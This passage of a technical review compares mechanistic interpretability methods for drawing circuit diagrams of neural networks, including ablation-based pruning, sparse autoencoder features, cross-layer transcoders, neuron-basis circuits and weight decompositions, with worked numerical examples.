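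Zhang built a similar protection into the comparison of pruned image classifiers. In each normalisation layer, a circuit must divide by the larger of its own divisor and the full model's, which prevents extra amplification. Zhang measured how well each circuit's decisions agreed with its own model's, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Removing the protection lowered agreement from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model, but only from 0.74 to about 0.70 for models with 90% of their weights removed. Without the protection, the comparison would have wrongly favoured the pruned models and made their circuits look smaller.

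Zhang also trained the masks to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels. A faithful circuit should repeat the model's mistakes, such as mistaking a particular alligator for a log, but training on correct labels rewards a circuit for fixing them. The resulting circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of test images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size.

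### What the replication leaves open

Drori's criticism concerns the pruning algorithm. It implies that small circuits found this way are weak evidence that training with sparse weights makes a network easier to understand. The training may still have that effect, but the comparison with dense models would have to be repeated with a method that finds faithful circuits.

Drori also set ablated nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their mean values. Drori chose zeros because they usually gave much smaller circuits, though one commenter on the post reported generally finding the opposite. Drori later thought that means might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. Drori's exact results therefore can't be applied to the circuits that Gao and colleagues published, although mean ablation involves the same kind of search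 over nodes.

Other kinds of diagram need the same checks. Drori expected circuits built from learned features to be more faithful, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that these circuits can also match a network's behaviour while obscuring how it works.

### Ablations chosen to break the circuit

A comment on Drori's post proposes a remedy for a problem with ablating everything outside a circuit at once, which is that important nodes may cancel each other out. Suppose node A contributes 1 to the output, B contributes −3 and C contributes 3, and the answer is correct whenever the total is positive. The full network's total is 1. Removing B and C leaves it at 1, so A alone appears to be the whole circuit. Removing only C lowers the total to −2 and makes the answer wrong, so the output depends on C as long as B is present.

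The commenter therefore suggests ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that a second algorithm chooses to maximise the error. A circuit passes only if it works no matter which of the other nodes are present. The commenter says this also removes the need to fix the normalisation divisors, presumably because a circuit can no longer depend on all the other nodes being absent.

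The second algorithm also needs limits. If it could choose a different subset for every input, it might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting small random effects. The commenter's group makes it use the same subset for a whole batch of inputs.

This test can be too strict in another way. If B and C cancel on every input, an explanation that leaves out both is arguably correct, yet the test would reject it because removing C alone changes the answer. Researchers could avoid this by treating neurons that always cancel as a single unit, but they would first have to identify those neurons.

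### Why ablating a whole neuron can't isolate a feature

Even a perfect ablation method acts on the whole neuron, so it can't separate the features that share it. Take the earlier neuron A, which adds 1 for a cat and 1 for a car. It could be part of either of two networks:

- The first also has a neuron for cars and outputs ReLU(A − car), which is 1 when there is a cat.
- The second also has a neuron for cats and outputs ReLU(A − cat), which is 1 when there is a car.

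The table shows what happens with a photograph that contains both a cat and a car.

| Change | First network's output | Second network's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the cat from the photograph | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the car from the photograph | 1 | 0 |

Ablating A gives the same result in both networks, although only the cat matters in the first and only the car in the second. Better replacement values don't distinguish the networks either. If cats and cars each appear independently in half of all photographs, A's mean activation is 1, and substituting it also gives an output of 0 in both. Substituting A's activations from random photographs gives an average output of 0.25 in both. The experiment shows that the output depends on A, but a researcher who had labelled A "cat neuron" could wrongly take the result as proof that the second network detects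 cats.

Testing the networks on photographs with only a cat or only a car would tell them apart. With only a cat, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. But researchers would have to know both features in advance and find inputs that contain one without the other. A test set designed for a single task often lacks such inputs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* makes a related criticism of circuit studies of one behaviour at a time, because a component can have other functions on other inputs.

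Ablating A also disrupts every other computation that uses it. If a later part of the network uses information about cars, it loses that information even when the researchers wanted to remove only the cat feature. To change one feature and leave the other alone, they would have to subtract 1 from A and, in the second network, also from the cat neuron. This intervenes on a direction in activation space, which a diagram with one node per neuron doesn't show.

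## Neurons, learned features or weight components as the units of a diagram

Changing one feature in a network may require changing several neurons together, so some researchers draw diagrams with other units as nodes. One alternative is the dictionary feature, which an auxiliary model learns from the network's activations. Another is the weight component, a piece of a weight matrix that can spread over many individual weights. Both could make a diagram clearer, but researchers must first construct these units, and how they do so affects what the diagram shows.

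### What a good unit must provide

A good unit for explaining a network meets four requirements:

1. It has one meaning over all inputs, including those that activate it weakly.
2. It has a causal role, so that changing the unit changes the output as its meaning implies.
3. Each behaviour involves few units, so that a person can follow them all.
4. It doesn't depend on the analyst's choices, such as the size of a dictionary.

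It is easy to choose units that meet some of these criteria at the expense of others. If each whole layer counts as one unit, every behaviour involves few units and each has a causal role, but none has a single meaning. If every sentence gets its own unit, each unit has a clear meaning, but a behaviour such as choosing a pronoun involves millions of units.

The fourth requirement stops analysts from picking units that suit their explanation. Neurons meet it better than any alternative, because two people who examine the same network find the same neurons. They may still disagree about which neurons belong in a circuit, since the result depends on the ablation and search methods.

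### Dictionary features as nodes

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that re-expresses a list of activations as a sum of a few learned directions. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* writes this as

a = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_D d_D + ε

Here a is the list of activations, each d is the direction of one dictionary feature, and each x is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. The last term, ε, is the remaining error. There are far more directions than neurons, so the dictionary can separate features in superposition.

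For the earlier neurons A and B, "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "car" has the direction (1, 1). If a photograph gives activations of 2.1 and 0.9, the autoencoder can describe them as the cat direction plus the car direction, with an error of (0.1, −0.1). Subtracting (1, 0) from the activations then removes only the cat's contribution.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) build circuits from such features. To find the important ones, they apply integrated gradients to pairs of inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". A node's score is the difference between its activations on the two inputs, multiplied by the average slope of the output as the activation moves from one value to the other.

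Suppose a node's activation rises from 0 to 4 and the output is ReLU(v − 3), where v is the activation. The slope is 0 until v reaches 3 and 1 after that, so its average is 0.25. The score is 4 × 0.25 = 1, which equals the change in the output. Using only the slope at 4 would give a score of 4. The same calculation can score an edge, with a later node's activation in place of the output.

Marks and colleagues also used the labels to improve a classifier. A person judged which of its features were irrelevant to the task, and ablating those features made the classifier generalise better. This is evidence for the first two requirements together, because the improvement depends on labels that a person can understand and on features that affect the output.

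### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder's features are hard to connect across layers because one feature can influence a feature in a later layer through thousands of neurons and their activation functions. A transcoder avoids this problem by approximating a whole block of neurons, called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It takes the block's input and predicts its output using features that are rarely active.

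*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a network's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The paper then draws an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the likely next tokens.

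In an attribution graph, an edge's value is the activation of the source feature multiplied by the virtual weight between the two features. The researchers hold the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values on the prompt, so the edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation function is applied. Each edge represents a contribution on one prompt, rather than a weight as in a connectivity diagram. An inactive feature therefore has no outgoing edges, however large its weights, and every prompt needs a new graph.

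For the prompt "36+59=" in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph contains separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. One feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it supports answers ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model's output was 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92.

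The graph also helps explain why the network needs an intermediate step. Suppose a feature adds one contribution from each number and is active when the total T is above zero. Then

T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

because the same four contributions appear on both sides. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right is positive too. The feature must then also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No single feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, so an earlier layer has to combine them first.

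### What the replacement leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features. With it in place, the model's most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was about 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

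The researchers add the missing activation back as error nodes, which makes the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a reader can't trace a path back beyond it. In one example, a user asked for malware in garbled text and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show where the refusal came from.

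Holding the attention patterns fixed can also hide steps that happen in them. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to features on option B but didn't show how the model had identified that option as correct.

Dictionary features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that the model completed with "during", but no feature was active on all 12. Features became narrower as the dictionary grew, so dictionary size affects both what a feature means and how many features a behaviour involves. Even after automatic pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so the researchers group related features by hand to make it readable.

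Some evidence suggests that the edges have causal meaning. The influence of one feature on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after an intervention, the replacement also changed much as the original network did, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The mismatch grew over later layers, so short paths in the graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

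### Two steps drawn as one

A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce every activation in a network and still give the wrong explanation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network receives four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d.

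The first layer has four neurons:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1)

The first two add up to 1 if a and b differ and to 0 otherwise, and the last two do the same for c and d. A neuron in the second layer adds all four activations, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. It outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

The transcoder reconstructed both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs but used no second-layer features. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. For instance, a feature that computes ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) equals 1 only when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. Four such features cover every case in which both pairs differ. The resulting diagram links the inputs to the final answer but has no edge from the intermediate results to the answer.

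Suppose a and c are 1, b and d are −1, and a researcher ablates the first neuron by setting it to zero. In the real network, the final neuron's total falls from 1 to 0. The lookup feature still writes 1, so the diagram wrongly implies that the first neuron doesn't affect the answer.

The usual training penalty encourages such shortcuts. It depends partly on the combined length of the vectors a feature writes, which grows slowly as the feature writes to more layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features, each writing one of those vectors, would have a total length of 4.

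A per-layer transcoder, whose features each write to only one layer, recovered the two steps in the toy network. In real language models, the two kinds of transcoder sometimes led to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. In GPT-2, the cross-layer version often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version had similar numbers throughout. This is only preliminary evidence for the proposed explanation, because nobody knows the true circuits in these models and either version could be wrong.

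Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a milder form of the problem. When a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven steps through Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into the first layer. The collapsed graph is easier to read, but it hides any interaction between the Copenhagen and Denmark features in the intermediate layers.

### The case for neurons

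Using neurons as units requires no auxiliary model and leaves no reconstruction error. The main argument for replacing them is that dictionary features give smaller and clearer circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the claim about size in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement benchmark that Marks and colleagues had used. After "The parents", for example, the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The benchmark has four sentence patterns, each with 300 sentence pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it.

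Arora and colleagues measured the model's preference as the difference between its raw scores for the two verbs. Faithfulness is the share of this preference that remains after mean-ablating everything outside the circuit, and completeness is the share that remains after ablating the circuit itself. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.4 without it, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

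In their comparison, Arora and colleagues take each neuron's activation straight from the activation function. Earlier circuit studies had treated the MLP's final outputs as neurons, but these outputs mix the neurons together and have no privileged basis. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits. Arora and colleagues then switched to a faster attribution method, RelP, which keeps the model's activations but calculates slopes as if each nonlinear operation were linear on the current input. For example, the activation function SiLU multiplies x by a factor between 0 and 1, and RelP treats that factor as fixed. At x = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. RelP uses 0.88 as the slope, and multiplying it by 2 gives the whole output. The ordinary slope, 1.09,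 would give 2.18.

RelP also holds attention patterns and normalisation divisors constant, and it halves the slopes wherever the model multiplies two activations. If the activations are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but multiplying each activation by its ordinary slope gives each a score of 6, so the scores add up to 12. Halving the slopes gives each a score of 3, so the scores add up to the product. These changes affect only the scores used to select neurons, and Arora and colleagues test the resulting circuits in the original model.

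With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. (The abstract gives only the order of magnitude, about 100.) The comparison included the residual stream and the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs, both as raw channels and as features from Llama Scope, a published collection of sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders' error terms could count as nodes, so the test didn't penalise their features for information the autoencoders failed to capture. Neurons did about as well as the MLP autoencoders' features, and experiments on two of Google's Gemma 2 models supported this result.

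Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but they set weakly active neurons to zero in that comparison. Arora and colleagues object that a fairer test would keep the same tracing method and replace only the transcoder features with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues also used varied text and scored how interpretable the units were, whereas Arora and colleagues measured circuit size on a narrow task and didn't include cross-layer transcoders in that benchmark.

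The number of edges is a bigger problem for a readable neuron diagram. Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed roughly 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

### Few neurons, but not one meaning each

Arora and colleagues also studied 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method selected 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these that had especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling the activations in five of the groups changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

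Changing the activation of one particular neuron in the "say a capital" group could by itself make the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that single neurons can have a specific causal role, at least on this task.

A small circuit can be faithful and complete even when each of its neurons has many meanings. In the earlier code that stores 4,950 features in 100 neurons, each neuron carries 99 features, but the circuit for any one feature contains just two neurons. When only that feature is present, setting either of the two to zero removes the output, and setting the other 98 neurons to zero changes nothing.

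The same could be true of the neurons that determine whether the model outputs "is" or "are", because the benchmark tests them on only four sentence patterns. The researchers chose the 23 labelled Dallas neurons partly for their clear descriptions, so those labels don't show how clear the descriptions of the other 234 are.

### Components of the weights

A connectivity diagram treats every weight as a separate part of the mechanism. Braun and colleagues, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), call this an assumption about how to divide the weights, and instead look for components that can each include many weights. A simple component has the form uvᵀ, where v is the direction it reads from the incoming activations and u is the direction it writes to the outgoing ones.

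The weights alone don't determine the division. Suppose two neurons each pass their activation unchanged to one neuron in the next layer. The weight matrix has a 1 for each of these two connections and 0 elsewhere, and one can divide it in two ways:

- One component copies the first activation and another copies the second.
- One component copies the average of the two activations to both outputs, and another copies half their difference to the outputs with opposite signs.

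Both pairs of components add up to the same matrix. Only one component of the first pair is needed at a time if every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the same is true of the second pair if every input is a multiple of (1, 1) or (1, −1). The connectivity diagram has the same two lines in both cases.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey set three aims for choosing components. The components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should involve as few matrices and directions as possible. Braun and colleagues' method keeps the k most important components on each input and trains them to reproduce the network's output.

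The newer method learns how important each component is on each input, then randomly weakens the less important ones during training. The output should stay the same no matter how much they are weakened. This resembles the earlier proposal to ablate random subsets of nodes. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applies the method to small transformers. The researcher still has to choose the number of components, so this approach doesn't fully meet the fourth requirement.

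Scaling to larger models is another difficulty. Bushnaq and colleagues demonstrated a successor called VPD on a four-layer language model in April 2026. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested it on one weight matrix in each of three larger models. They gave a language model four passages that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The language model chose correctly 37% of the time for VPD's components in GPT-2, 20% in Gemma 2 2B and 22% in Qwen-3-8B.

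Cao and colleagues' own method scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It ties each component to a feature learned from the activations, and it trains the components to reproduce the matrix's own output rather than only the model's final output. Removing selected components in Qwen-3-8B was also 6.7 times as precise as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. The developers of a rival method produced these results, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The results still suggest that useful weight components may need information from the activations, which would make them depend on choices similar to those behind a dictionary.

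### Sparse factors of a finished network

Weight components can still have dense connections, since u and v may have a nonzero entry for every neuron. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) address this by approximating a trained weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They adjust A and B in turn, keeping only a fixed number of nonzero entries.

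On one matrix in GPT-2, the method needed a few thousand tokens of text to reach a low error, while transcoders and other trained replacements needed about a million. At the same prediction loss, its circuits for four tasks had far fewer edges. Its circuits also had fewer edges in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, again with only one matrix replaced. Two exact factorisations with dense connections needed more edges than the sparse one, so splitting a matrix into units isn't enough by itself to keep circuits small.

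Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after they adjusted the remaining weights. A transformer trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights reached a loss of 3.45 after training on about 140 times as much text. That transformer lacked the activation sparsity that Gao and colleagues use, so the comparison wasn't a full test of their approach.

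The circuit scores compare each circuit with its own replacement network, not the original. Yan and colleagues adjusted the full replacement's weights to predict text rather than to copy the original GPT-2, so the replacement could have learned to compute some answers differently. A circuit can therefore score perfectly without explaining the original network.

Evidence about what the units mean is limited. Yan and colleagues inspected six high-ranking units in a circuit for comparing numbers and linked four of them to numbers, quantities or measurements. They based each label only on the unit's 20 strongest activations in a sample of 2,048 tokens. They also found interactions between units and caution against assuming that every unit is independent or monosemantic.

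The units also depend on what the analyst wants to preserve. At 75% sparsity, fitting A and B to the weights alone reconstructed the matrix more accurately than fitting them to activations, with an error of 0.366 compared with 0.415. But fitting to activations preserved the model's predictions better.

The table compares the candidates on the four requirements.

| Unit | One meaning over all inputs | Causal role | Few units per behaviour | Independence from the analyst's choices |
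|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Often not, and small circuits don't test it | Strong evidence on some tasks, but ablation affects every feature in the neuron | About 200 for verb agreement, with many edges | High for the neurons, lower for the choice of circuit |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Often clearer than neurons, but sometimes too narrow | Researchers can change one feature at a time, apart from the error term | About as many as neurons for verb agreement | Low, because the dictionary's size and training matter |
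| Cross-layer transcoder features | Often clear, but sometimes too narrow | Good over short paths, but the graph can skip steps | Often hundreds per prompt after pruning | Low, because the dictionary, penalty and manual grouping matter |
| Weight components | Varies greatly with the method | Precise edits with one method, near random with another | Few by design on any one input | Low, because many divisions fit the same weights |
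| Sparse-factor units | Little evidence so far | Shown mainly inside the replacement network | Fewer units and edges than transcoders in the tests | Low, because the sparsity level and fitting goal matter |
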